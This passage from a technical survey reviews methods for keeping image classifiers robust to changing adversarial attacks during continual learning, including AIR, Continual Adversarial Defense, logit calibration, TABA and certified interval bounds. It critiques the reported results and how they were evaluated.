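When the hardest attack came first, AIR came close to joint training under PGD and exceeded it on the other two tasks. Freezing the feature extractor did too, possibly because the features learned first were already good enough for the later tasks. AIR's advantage is that it also works in the opposite order, where it scored 75.8% on unaltered images and 43.1% under PGD. The frozen features scored only 38.0% on unaltered images in that order.

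Zhou and Hua suggest that AIR can beat joint training because learning one attack prepares the network for the next. But at least one of these comparisons is doubtful. For networks trained jointly on unaltered images and FGSM, the paper gives FGSM accuracy as 47.7% in one column and 57.7% in another, even though joint training doesn't learn the two in any order. AIR's 51.5% beats only the first figure.

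The tests also used only FGSM and PGD. Zhou and Hua left out AutoAttack because researchers normally use it for evaluation rather than training, but this doesn't justify omitting it from an evaluation.

One experiment suggests that their PGD attack was too weak. They trained a network against pixel changes of up to 8/255 and then up to 80/255. With plain adversarial training, it scored 36.6% against the smaller changes and 39.4% against the larger ones. An attacker with the larger limit can make every change that the smaller limit allows, so an effective attack should have done at least as much damage. If PGD took its usual ten steps of 2/255, it could move a pixel by at most 20/255 from where it started, a quarter of the larger limit.

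### A separate model that learns from captured attacks

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the defence model, to classify attacked images. For each input, a small third network sets the weight given to each classifier's logits. It should give the original classifier most of the weight on ordinary images, to preserve accuracy on them.

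The defence model first trains on a large set of images altered by PGD, after which its feature extractor stays frozen. It then adapts to each new attack from ten labelled examples per class:

1. It discards any examples it already classifies correctly.
2. It adds a separate output for each class under the new attack. If there are ten classes and cats are class 3, a cat altered by the second new attack has the label 23.
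3. It trains the new outputs for four passes over the examples.
4. It stores the average features of each class under that attack as a prototype, and replays these prototypes in later updates instead of images.

To make a prediction, the system divides the highest-scoring label by ten and keeps the remainder, so 3, 13 and 23 all mean "cat". The defence model can therefore put cat images altered by different attacks in different parts of the feature space, whereas AIR is designed to bring them together.

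With only ten examples per class, the new outputs could easily overfit. The initial training therefore reserves space for them by including spare outputs for future kinds of attack. It assigns blends of two classes' features to these spare outputs, which keeps the real classes compact. The defender has to choose the number of spare outputs in advance, which means guessing how many new kinds of attack will arrive.

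In a test on ImageNet-100 with nine attacks that all used an L∞ limit, the system correctly classified 82% to 84% of attacked images and 88.1% of clean ones. The original classifier alone classified 89.8% of clean images correctly. Attacks with different limits were harder to defend against. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all the attacks so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after eight more attacks. A version with plentiful examples and a separate defence model for each attack stayed at about 95%, so most of the decline came from the limited data and memory.

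In a shorter test with four attacks, the full system averaged 85.3%, compared with 71.8% without the reserved space and 78.5% without the stored prototypes.

These accuracies depend on an attacker who knows the original classifier's design and training data but not that a defence exists. Every attacked image was designed to fool the original classifier, not the network that finally classifies it. An attacker who knew about the defence could target all three networks together, or alter an image so that the third network mistakes it for an ordinary one, which would send it back to the undefended classifier. Wang, Ling and colleagues did not test such attacks.

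The system also needs someone to collect attacked images and label them correctly. The proposed sources are web crawlers, security staff and users, so an attacker might be able to submit poisoned examples. Step 1 would make this worse. If an attacker labels a cat as a dog and the defence model recognises the cat, the system counts this as an error and keeps the example. If a class has nine honest examples and one mislabelled one, and the model already classifies seven of the honest ones correctly, filtering out those seven raises the poisoned share from a tenth to a third.

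### Newer variations

Later methods share more between attacks or use less data. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds small trainable modules to a frozen image network. All attacks share these modules, but each attack has its own router, which controls how they are combined. Another component, trained on the stored mean and spread of each attack's features, selects a router for each input.

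After five attacks on ImageNet-1K, the system scored 68.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.4% for an earlier method that stores past examples. The results of a different test, with L∞, L2 and L1 limits, probably contain an error. For all seven methods, union accuracy is identical to accuracy under the L1 attack, which would mean that every image classified correctly under L1 was also classified correctly under the other two. The union figures may instead be the lowest of the three accuracies.

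*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines few-shot adaptation with a loss that pushes clean examples away from the decision boundary. The method also replays artificial features drawn from a statistical model of each past attack.

The same problem arises in language models, where attackers keep finding new forms of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). *COPA* (2026) trains a model on nine variants in turn and replays a balanced number of old examples from each. It replays an example more often when the model only weakly prefers the safe response to the unsafe one. This resembles the fine-tuning strategy that favours whichever attacks currently cause the most errors.

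### When the classes change too

In *Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2025) return to the class-incremental setting, with a learner that sees each example only once. Their method, DSEF, makes two versions of the upper layers of a large pre-trained image network, one frozen and one trainable. For each task, it adds a small classifier, called an expert, that uses features from both.

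Training on a new task changes the trainable layers, which could disrupt the older experts. DSEF therefore penalises changes in those experts' outputs and in the overall distribution of their features, including those for attacked images. After each task, it copies the trainable layers into the frozen ones, so the next task starts from an updated reference. New experts also reuse the features of old ones, giving more weight to experts whose predictions are more informative about the new labels.

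Ye and colleagues included AIR in their comparison. The replay method in the table stored 500 examples.

| Accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 49.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Dark experience replay with adversarial training | 91.5 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| DSEF | 90.7 | 79.8 | 90.9 |

DSEF's reported robustness is unreliable because its accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than on clean images. AutoAttack did less damage than PGD on all four datasets in the paper, even though it includes improved versions of PGD. The attack must have failed for some reason other than the network's robustness, such as gradients that gave it no useful direction. DSEF's true robustness could be much lower than reported.

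The four main methods make different assumptions about the attacker and keep different things between updates.

| Method | What changes over time | What the attacker knows | What the defender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised continual robust training | Attacks, with new limits | The current model | All training images and the code for every attack |
| AIR | Attacks, mostly within one limit | The current model | The previous model |
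| Continual Adversarial Defense | Attacks, with old or new limits | The original classifier, but not the defence | The original classifier and one prototype per class and attack |
| DSEF | Classes | The model, though AutoAttack appears to have failed | An expert for each task and a frozen copy of the upper layers |

AIR's result in the DSEF comparison is direct evidence that success against a sequence of attacks does not carry over to new classes. AIR kept 41% to 45% accuracy under PGD in its own CIFAR-10 tests, but only 3.9% in the DSEF comparison, where the classes arrived in stages. That comparison also allowed only one pass over the data, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from adding classes.

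There are good reasons to expect a large drop, though. When only the attack changes, every update contains correctly labelled examples of every class, so the network can adjust all its boundaries together. AIR makes its substitutes from the new images, so they also cover every class. But if the new images show only horses and ships, altering and blending them produces no cats. The defender also can't replay an old attack on cats without cat images to alter.

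*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that when a learner combines adversarial training with a small replay memory, it forgets old classes faster. Its gradients also become misleading, which can make it look more robust than it is.

A new class can also bring a boundary closer to old examples even if the learner forgets nothing. In the earlier example of classes on a line, with means at 0 for A and 4 for B, an A point at −1 is 3 units from the boundary. If the learner adds a class with its mean at −4, a second boundary appears at −2, 1 unit from that point. An attack that moves inputs by 1.5 units could then push the point across a boundary, which it couldn't do before. A test with fixed classes can't reveal this weakness.

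## Adversarial training, replay selection and certified bounds

Many of the methods described so far build on adversarial training. As Mądry and colleagues formulated it, adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the loss ℓ under the most harmful change δ in the permitted set S. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on that worst-case loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so each training step runs PGD to find a harmful change and then updates θ to reduce the loss on the altered example.

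A continual learner with replay can use the same objective by drawing examples from both the new task and its memory. In *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner*, Xiaoyue Mi and colleagues tested this direct combination on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives class-incremental results, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Clean accuracy lost on earlier tasks (points) |
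|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stored images, ordinary | 48.8 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| 200 stored images, adversarial | 28.2 | 17.9 | 80.6 |
| 5,120 stored images, ordinary | 83.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 |
| 5,120 stored images, adversarial | 61.9 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| No stored images, adversarial | 19.3 | 15.7 | 91.9 |
| All data at once, adversarial | 79.3 | 50.9 | – |

With either memory size, adversarial training lowered the learner's clean accuracy by over 20 points and made it forget more. The learner with 200 stored images was only about two points more robust than one with no memory, which recognised little beyond the last two classes. Given the same small memory, three replay methods with more elaborate designs forgot less, but they scored only 14% to 17% under PGD because they learned new tasks less well.

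### Why attacked images speed up forgetting

Mi and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting to the conflict that FLAIR also tries to remove. An attack raises an old class's probability, and the loss pushes that class's logit down in proportion. During training, they measured consistently larger gradients from attacked images than from clean ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the measurement combines the push on old classes with the push on the other new class and the pull towards the correct one. Correcting the push on old classes is a better test of the explanation.

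Their correction, called logit calibration, subtracts a quantity v from each class's logit h before computing the training loss:

$$h_i^{\text{lc}}=h_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples of class i, so the correction lowers the logits of rare classes more. In the second CIFAR-10 task, a memory of 200 images holds about 100 of each old class, while each new class has 5,000. Leaving α aside, v is about 4.6 for an old class and 0.7 for a new one, and this difference divides the odds of the old class against the new one by 50. Suppose the model gives an attacked image of a new class a 60% probability of belonging to an old class and 40% of belonging to the correct one. After the correction, the old class gets 3%, and the loss pushes its logit down about a twentieth as hard.

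The correction has the opposite effect on replayed images. If the network assigns a stored image a probability of 90% for its correct old class and 10% for a new one, the correction raises the new class to 85%. The loss then pushes the new class down more than eight times as hard as it would without the correction.

Mi and colleagues set α to 3.5. Subtracting the same constant from every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so α must differ between classes, and their results suggest that it further protects the old classes. The network also has outputs for classes that haven't arrived yet. The formula would give these an infinite v because they have no examples, so Mi and colleagues use the average v of the classes seen so far.

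### Misleading gradients

The other problem they identify is gradient obfuscation, in which a network's gradients don't reliably show which input changes would make it misclassify. Such a network can withstand PGD without being robust, because a different attack will find changes that PGD misses. Gradient obfuscation also makes adversarial training less effective, since the training examples are generated from the same gradients.

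Mi and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting on the few stored images. They compared the directions of the learner's gradients with those of a network adversarially trained on all the data at once. The directions agreed only weakly, but agreed more with a larger memory. Two networks can have different gradients for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that either set misleads an attacker.

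A large gap between PGD and other attacks would be a clearer sign of misleading gradients. Plain adversarial training with 200 stored images shows little gap, scoring 17.9% under PGD and 16.9% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* also reports tests with RayS, an attack that queries the model without using gradients. A TRADES learner with 200 stored images scored 7.6% under RayS, about half its 15.5% under AutoAttack. With 5,120 stored images, RayS did slightly less damage than AutoAttack. If the RayS figures are accuracies measured in the same way, they suggest that misleading gradients are mainly a problem for small memories.

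### Leaving fragile examples out of the memory

To reduce the overfitting, Mi and colleagues choose stored examples by how hard they are to attack. Adversarial training already runs a ten-step PGD attack on each image. They count the steps at which the network misclassifies the altered image and call this count k. The memory then takes a random sample of m images from those below a cut-off ρ:

$$M\leftarrow\text{RandomSample}\left(\{x: k_x<\rho\},\,m\right),\qquad \rho=5$$

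An image that the network gets wrong from the third step onwards has a k of 8, so the learner doesn't store it. An image that the network gets wrong only from the seventh step onwards has a k of 4, so the learner may store it. A high k usually means that the image is close to the decision boundary. The selection reuses computation from training, and together with the logit correction it added about two seconds to training passes of roughly six minutes.

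The next table shows class-incremental accuracy without and with both changes.

| Dataset and memory size | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | Adversarial | 28.2 → 35.7 | 17.9 → 18.4 | 16.9 → 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | TRADES | 22.4 → 43.3 | 15.7 → 19.9 | 15.5 → 18.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | Adversarial | 61.9 → 64.3 | 27.3 → 31.3 | 26.7 → 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | TRADES | 20.4 → 39.8 | 16.3 → 23.1 | 16.2 → 22.0 |
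| CIFAR-100, 500 | Adversarial | 11.9 → 24.1 | 5.7 → 7.1 | 5.5 → 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | TRADES | 7.6 → 23.2 | 5.4 → 9.9 | 5.1 → 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Adversarial | 18.8 → 31.9 | 7.2 → 9.6 | 7.0 → 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | TRADES | 9.5 → 28.7 | 5.4 → 12.8 | 5.0 → 11.0 |

Every figure improved, but clean accuracy usually rose much more than robust accuracy. Even the best CIFAR-10 learner was far less robust than a network trained on all the data at once. Results also varied widely between the three runs. With TRADES and 5,120 stored images, clean accuracy after the changes had a standard deviation of 12 points. For adversarial training with 200 images, one table gives 35.7% and another gives 47.7% for what appears to be the same result.

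The method helped a vision transformer more, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 17.7% to 30.2%. On Tiny ImageNet it made almost no difference, and accuracy under AutoAttack was below 3% in every case.

Adding the parts separately to TRADES, with 200 stored CIFAR-10 images, shows where the gains came from.

| Parts in use | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Robust accuracy lost on earlier tasks (points) |
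|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.4 | 15.7 | 65.0 |
| Selection only | 18.2 | 15.5 | not reported |
| Calibration only | 37.9 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Calibration and selection | 37.5 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| Both, with the average v for future classes | 43.3 | 19.9 | 30.8 |

Calibration produced most of the improvement in robust accuracy, which supports the explanation that attacked images suppress old classes too strongly. Selection alone did not improve robust accuracy. Adding it to calibration raised accuracy under PGD by 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

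Selection did help when the network was told the task, raising accuracy under PGD from 51.3% to 59.5%. However, a cut-off of 10, which leaves out only images that fail at all ten steps, gave 59.9%. The benefit may come from dropping images that the network gets wrong almost at once, rather than from avoiding the wider area around the boundary.

Mi and colleagues also tried an attack that applies the logit correction while searching for harmful changes, as an attacker who knew about the defence might. The learner scored 41.8% under the AutoAttack version of this attack and 18.4% under ordinary AutoAttack, so the adapted version is too weak to be a useful test of the defence.

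### Training on mixtures near the boundary

An earlier method deliberately uses images near the decision boundary. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on iCaRL and applies both iCaRL's classification loss and its distillation loss to attacked images. It also adds task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), which creates extra training images between old and new classes.

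The learner marks an image as a boundary example if the network misclassified its attacked version during the previous pass over the data. It keeps one set of boundary examples from the memory and another from the new task. It then blends an old image with a new one:

$$\bar{x}=\lambda x_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{new}},\qquad \bar{y}=\lambda y_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)y_{\text{new}}$$

The weight λ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so each blend is close to half old and half new, and its label is split in the same proportions. The learner trains on an adversarially perturbed version of each blend. Every blend includes an old class, which partly offsets the shortage of old images. In the last CIFAR-10 task, a memory of 2,000 images holds 250 of each old class, while the new task supplies 5,000 of each new class.

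Like iCaRL, TABA fills its memory with images whose features together approximate the class mean, rather than with boundary examples. As a separate alternative, Bai and colleagues tested a memory that included boundary examples. They also tested ordinary Mixup, which blends any two images in any proportion.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
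|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 67.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| With adversarial training | 60.4 | 36.8 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 10.0 |
| Also storing boundary examples | 66.5 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 38.1 | 6.5 |
| Also Mixup | 47.0 | 33.1 | 20.4 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| Also TABA | 66.0 | 38.4 | 19.7 | 45.2 | 11.2 |

TABA raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three points on CIFAR-10 and about one on CIFAR-100. Mixup was slightly more robust than TABA on CIFAR-10 but lost far more clean accuracy. The PGD test used only seven steps and greatly overstated robustness. Storing boundary examples seemed to do no harm on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but it reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by a third. Bai and colleagues attacked only the current model, whereas Kim and Lee examined attacks carried over from earlier stages.

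When Bai and colleagues turned Mixup into TABA one change at a time, only clean accuracy improved steadily. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 20.4% to 15.5% when they blended only boundary examples, was 15.9% after they also paired old images with new ones, and rose to 19.7% once they narrowed the range of λ. Much of TABA's robustness may therefore depend on blending images nearly equally, though they did not test that change alone.

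### Near the boundary or away from it?

Bai and colleagues use boundary examples because attacks succeed on them most easily, so these examples reveal most about where the boundary is weak. Mi and colleagues keep such examples out of the memory because a small set of them may represent the class poorly. The two approaches are compatible, since TABA blends boundary examples during training but stores more typical ones.

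Storing boundary examples can represent a class's border with an existing neighbour well but distort the side where a new class later appears. For example, if classes A and B lie on a line with means at 0 and 4, A's boundary examples lie near 2. If half of A's stored examples are typical ones near 0 and the other half lie near 2, their mean is about 1. When a new class arrives with its mean at −4, a nearest-mean classifier puts the new boundary at −1.5 instead of −2, which raises the error on A from 2.3% to 6.7%.

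Neither method protects the memory itself. Mi and colleagues' selection might keep out some mislabelled images, since the network's prediction would usually differ from a false label at every step of the attack. But *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* considers an attacker who can write to the memory and changes the labels after the selection is over and the learner has rebuilt the memory.

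### Bounding every permitted change

Adversarial training can miss the worst permitted change, because PGD finds only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an upper bound. It starts with a box containing every permitted version of the image and computes a box that contains every possible output.

If a layer multiplies its input by the weights W and adds b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes

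$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of each interval. The calculation needs only about twice the work of an ordinary prediction.

Take a single layer with two inputs and two logits:

$$z_1=3x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1+2x_2$$

For the input (0.6, 0.2), the logits are 2.0 and 1.0, so the network picks class 1. If an attacker can change each input value by up to 0.1, the first logit can move by at most (3 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.4 and the second by at most (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. The first logit therefore stays between 1.6 and 2.4, and the second between 0.7 and 1.3. Since 1.6 is greater than 1.3, no permitted change can alter the answer, and the input is certified.

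With changes of up to 0.2, the intervals become 1.2 to 2.8 and 0.4 to 1.6. They overlap, so the certificate fails, although the input is still safe. The first logit is lowest when both inputs fall, and the second is highest when both rise, which can't happen together. Bounding the difference between the logits, 2x₁ − x₂, avoids this error. The difference equals 1.0 at the original input and can fall by at most (2 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.6, so the first logit stays at least 0.4 above the second. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the bounds on such differences.

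In a deeper network, each hidden layer still adds impossible combinations to the box, so the bounds loosen with each one. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) reports that they can be very loose even in moderately sized networks. It gives this looseness as the reason an earlier continual learner that used interval bounds was unstable, with learning rates that ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰.

### A generated network for each task

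*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) combines interval bounds with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Each task has a short list of trainable numbers, called an embedding, which the hypernetwork turns into a complete set of weights for a classifier. The system can therefore regenerate an old task's classifier without storing the task's images or the classifier's weights.

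Training on a new task changes the hypernetwork, which could change the classifiers it generates for earlier tasks. To limit this, SHIELD penalises the squared difference between the weights the hypernetwork generated for each earlier task before the update and those it generates now. This applies old–new consistency to weights instead of outputs.

SHIELD makes each classifier robust by training it on the worst case that the interval bounds allow. It takes the lower bound of the correct class's logit and the upper bounds of all the others, then computes cross-entropy from these values. In the example with changes of 0.1, the worst-case logits are 1.6 and 1.3, which give the correct class a probability of 57% instead of the ordinary 73%. Wide boxes can disrupt early training, so SHIELD starts with the ordinary loss and no box. It then enlarges the box and shifts weight to the worst-case loss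 until the two losses count equally at the halfway point.

Interval MixUp extends this to blended images. If two images have weights λ and 1 − λ, the box around the blend has a half-width of

$$\varepsilon'=|2\lambda-1|\,\varepsilon$$

A blend that is 90% one image gets a box 80% of the full size, and an equal blend gets no box. The correct answer for an equal blend is split evenly between the two images' labels, so requiring the same answer across a wide box would make training harder. Smaller boxes also give tighter bounds. TABA takes nearly the opposite approach, concentrating on almost equal blends and attacking each one.

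The table compares SHIELD with double gradient projection after ten tasks. In the first three rows, the system receives the identity of the task each image comes from.

| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double gradient projection | 81.6 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 32.1 |
| SHIELD | 80.9 | 85.6 | 60.9 | 56.2 |
| SHIELD with Interval MixUp | 80.1 | 82.9 | 63.1 | 57.9 |
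| SHIELD, task not given | 79.8 | 36.9 | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The interval bounds explain only part of SHIELD's large lead on the two harder datasets. When Krukowski and colleagues removed the interval loss on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.1% to 56.6%, still 20 points above double gradient projection. The hypernetwork probably contributed much of the rest. When they replaced it with EWC, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.5% to 16.0%. The two methods were also tested on different networks, because the figures for double gradient projection come from the original paper by Ru and colleagues.

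Krukowski and colleagues assume that Ru and colleagues accidentally switched the clean and FGSM columns of their CIFAR-100 results, which would explain the implausible FGSM scores. If so, double gradient projection scored 67.2% on clean images, not 48.0%, and blocking the extra directions raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it.

SHIELD's scores are not comparable with those of Mi and colleagues. On the harder datasets, the task was known, so SHIELD's classifiers only had to choose among that task's five or ten classes. The training boxes were also much smaller, at 0.005 (about 1.3/255) on CIFAR-100 and 2/255 on miniImageNet.

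### What the certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that no change within the stated radius can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Krukowski and colleagues report that, in a single run with Interval MixUp, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified came close to clean accuracy. The AutoAttack scores measure accuracy only against the attacks that were run. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack apparently allowed changes of 2/255, more than the radius used in training.

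Learning another task can invalidate an old certificate. Krukowski and colleagues define an image's certified margin as the lowest possible logit of the correct class minus the highest possible logit of any other. They state that the image stays certified if the update changes no logit by more than half this margin. With a margin of 0.3, for example, each logit could move by 0.15. The correct class could then fall by 0.15 and its rival rise by 0.15, which would just close the gap.

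However, their condition measures the change only at the unaltered image. As with distillation, the new outputs can match the old ones at that point and still change much more sharply nearby. For the guarantee to hold, the change would have to stay within the limit throughout the box. The penalty on generated weights makes large changes less likely, but the system can't check this condition for old images, which it no longer has.

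The certificate also assumes that the system uses the right task's classifier. When the task is unknown, SHIELD generates the classifier for every task, runs the image through each, and uses the most confident prediction. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack then falls from 67.5% to 23.1%, mostly because the system chooses the wrong classifier. An attacker can also try to make the wrong classifier more confident, which bounds on one classifier's answer don't prevent.

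The guarantee doesn't cover poisoned training data. As with perturbation consistency, once the network has learned a false label, IBP can certify the wrong answer for every small variation of an image. For the images it covers, a certificate does guarantee that a backdoor trigger can't alter the answer if it changes each pixel by less than the radius. But a typical trigger, such as a bright square in one corner, changes a few pixels by far more than 2/255.

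## Contrastive losses that tighten class clusters

Adversarial training and certified bounds limit how far a small change to an input can move a model's output. A contrastive loss instead pulls features of the same class together and pushes features of different classes apart, so a feature must change more before it reaches a decision boundary. However, an attacker changes the input, and a sensitive feature extractor can turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the features. Most contrastive continual learners were designed to reduce forgetting, and several were never tested against an attack.

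### The supervised contrastive loss

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced the version of the loss that uses class labels. The learner makes two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping, and takes each copy in turn as the anchor. The other copies with the anchor's label are its positives, and the copies with different labels are its negatives. The loss for anchor i is

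$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}$$

Here P(i) is the set of positives. The cosine similarity s between two features is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The fraction is the positive's share of a sum over every other copy in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much more the most similar copies count in that sum.

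If an anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its one positive and similarities of 0.2 and −0.5 to its two negatives, then at a temperature of 0.1 the exponentials of similarity divided by temperature are about 2,981, 7.4 and 0.007. The positive has 99.8% of the total, so the loss is about 0.002. If an attack on the anchor lowers its similarity to the positive to 0.4 and raises its similarity to the first negative to 0.5, the positive's share falls to 27% and the loss rises to about 1.31.

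Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the total. In the attacked case, the nearer negative has 73% and the other has 0.003%, so nearly all the push acts on the nearer one. At a temperature of 1, their shares would be 44% and 16%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the nearest other class, which is usually the one an attacker would target.

Random crops seldom alter an image the way a deliberate attack does, so ordinary contrastive training rarely produces an anchor that resembles an attacked image. The loss directly trains the network to resist attacks only if some of the altered copies come from an attack.

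### From feature distance to input distance

If a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class prototype, the boundary between two classes is the set of features equally far from both prototypes. For a feature z in class a, with prototypes μ, the distance to the nearest boundary is

$$d(z)=\min_{b\neq a}\frac{\lVert z-\mu_b\rVert^2-\lVert z-\mu_a\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_b-\mu_a\rVert}$$

In the earlier example of classes on a line, with means at 0 and 4, a point of class A at 1.2 is (2.8² − 1.2²)/8 = 0.8 from the decision boundary.

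As with the score gap earlier, dividing this distance by a Lipschitz constant gives a safe radius for the input. Here L is the constant of the encoder (the feature extractor):

$$r=\frac{d(z)}{L}$$

With L at 4, the point at 1.2 has a safe radius of 0.2. If training halves the spread of both classes without moving their means, the point moves to 0.6 and its distance to the boundary grows to 1.4. The safe radius then grows to 0.35 if L is still 4, but if L has risen to 7, the radius stays at 0.2 despite the tighter clusters.

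L may rise because tightening increases the difference between the classes' features while the images stay the same distance apart. Suppose the two most similar images from classes A and B are 2 units apart in input space and have features at 1.2 and 2.8. The features differ by 1.6, so L is at least 1.6/2 = 0.8 and the safe radius is at most 0.8/0.8 = 1. After tightening, the features are at 0.6 and 3.4. They now differ by 2.8, so L is at least 1.4 and the radius is still at most 1.4/1.4 = 1. This limit is half the distance between the images, and no arrangement of features can guarantee a larger radius for both. Tightening can help only when the encoder is more sensitive than it needs to be, and only if training doesn't make it even more sensitive.

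Contrastive learners usually scale every feature vector to length 1, so they can't widen the gaps between clusters just by making all the features larger. The encoder's output can still change steeply between one cluster and the next.

### Evidence on tightness and robustness

Late in training, the features of each class often shrink to almost a single point and the class means spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) compared networks trained to resist attacks and found severe collapse after plain adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images, but none after TRADES. Since TRADES also makes networks robust, robustness doesn't require tight clusters. Tight clusters don't guarantee robustness either, because ordinary training commonly produces them in networks that small attacks defeat.

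The same study built simple nearest-neighbour classifiers on the features of individual layers. In ordinarily trained networks, the early layers were fairly robust, but robustness fell quickly in later layers. This fits the argument about sensitivity, but the study concludes that the link between neural collapse and robustness is still unclear.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* also reports that networks trained with its loss made fewer errors on noisy, blurred and compressed photographs than networks trained with cross-entropy. Unlike attacks, these corruptions are not chosen to push a particular image across a decision boundary.

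A more direct test comes from outside continual learning. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class and is unrelated to distilling one model into another. Its contrastive loss treats attacked copies as positives, so it pulls an image towards its own attacked version and pushes both away from other classes. A separate part of the method trains on the most vulnerable images first. The table gives average accuracy over several attacks, with ten synthetic images per class.

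| Accuracy under attack (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 24.8 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 23.8 |
| Contrastive loss only | 26.0 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 24.7 |
| Vulnerable images first | 26.7 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 25.3 |
| Both | 28.4 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 26.6 |

The contrastive loss alone added 0.7 to 1.6 points, mostly against pixel changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. The gain is consistent but small. Because the loss included attacked images, the result is little evidence about a contrastive loss that uses only random crops.

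### Clusters that drift between tasks

In a continual learner, a cluster also has to stay in place while later tasks change the encoder. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Neural Collapse Contrastive*, credit *Co²L* (2021) with bringing supervised contrastive learning to this problem. Co²L trains the encoder first, then fits a classifier on top.

Co²L uses only images from the new task as anchors, with replayed images appearing only as negatives. It also adds a consistency constraint between the old and new encoders, called relation distillation. For each image, each encoder converts the image's similarities to the rest of the batch into a set of proportions, and the loss penalises any difference between the two sets.

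With 500 stored images, using only new anchors improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8% over the ordinary contrastive loss. Relation distillation improved accuracy by 22% with stored images and 11% without them. These gains are relative, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. *Co²L* suggests that distillation may be the main reason it outperforms other methods.

Relation distillation preserves the arrangement of the features but not their position. If an update rotated every feature by the same angle, the similarities and the loss would stay the same, but a prototype stored before the rotation would be in the wrong place. Clusters of old classes can also drift into the region where a new class is forming.

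Dang and colleagues therefore fix the prototypes before training begins. For K classes, they choose K directions that are all equally far apart, with a similarity between any two of

$$\mu_i\cdot\mu_j=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With ten classes this is −0.11, an angle of about 96°. Training pulls each image towards its class's prototype and towards other images of the class. It also pushes new images away from the prototypes of old classes, which stand in for old images that the learner no longer has.

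Pulling images too strongly towards prototypes is a problem for those that share features with several classes and belong between clusters. A strong pull towards new prototypes can also move the old classes. The method therefore keeps both the pull between images and the pull towards prototypes. Its distillation loss first preserves similarities between images, then gradually shifts towards preserving similarities between images and prototypes.

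The table shows class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Dang and colleagues changed the parts.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | No memory | 200 stored images | 500 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co²L's contrastive loss, no distillation | 53.3 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| New contrastive loss, no distillation | 53.6 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
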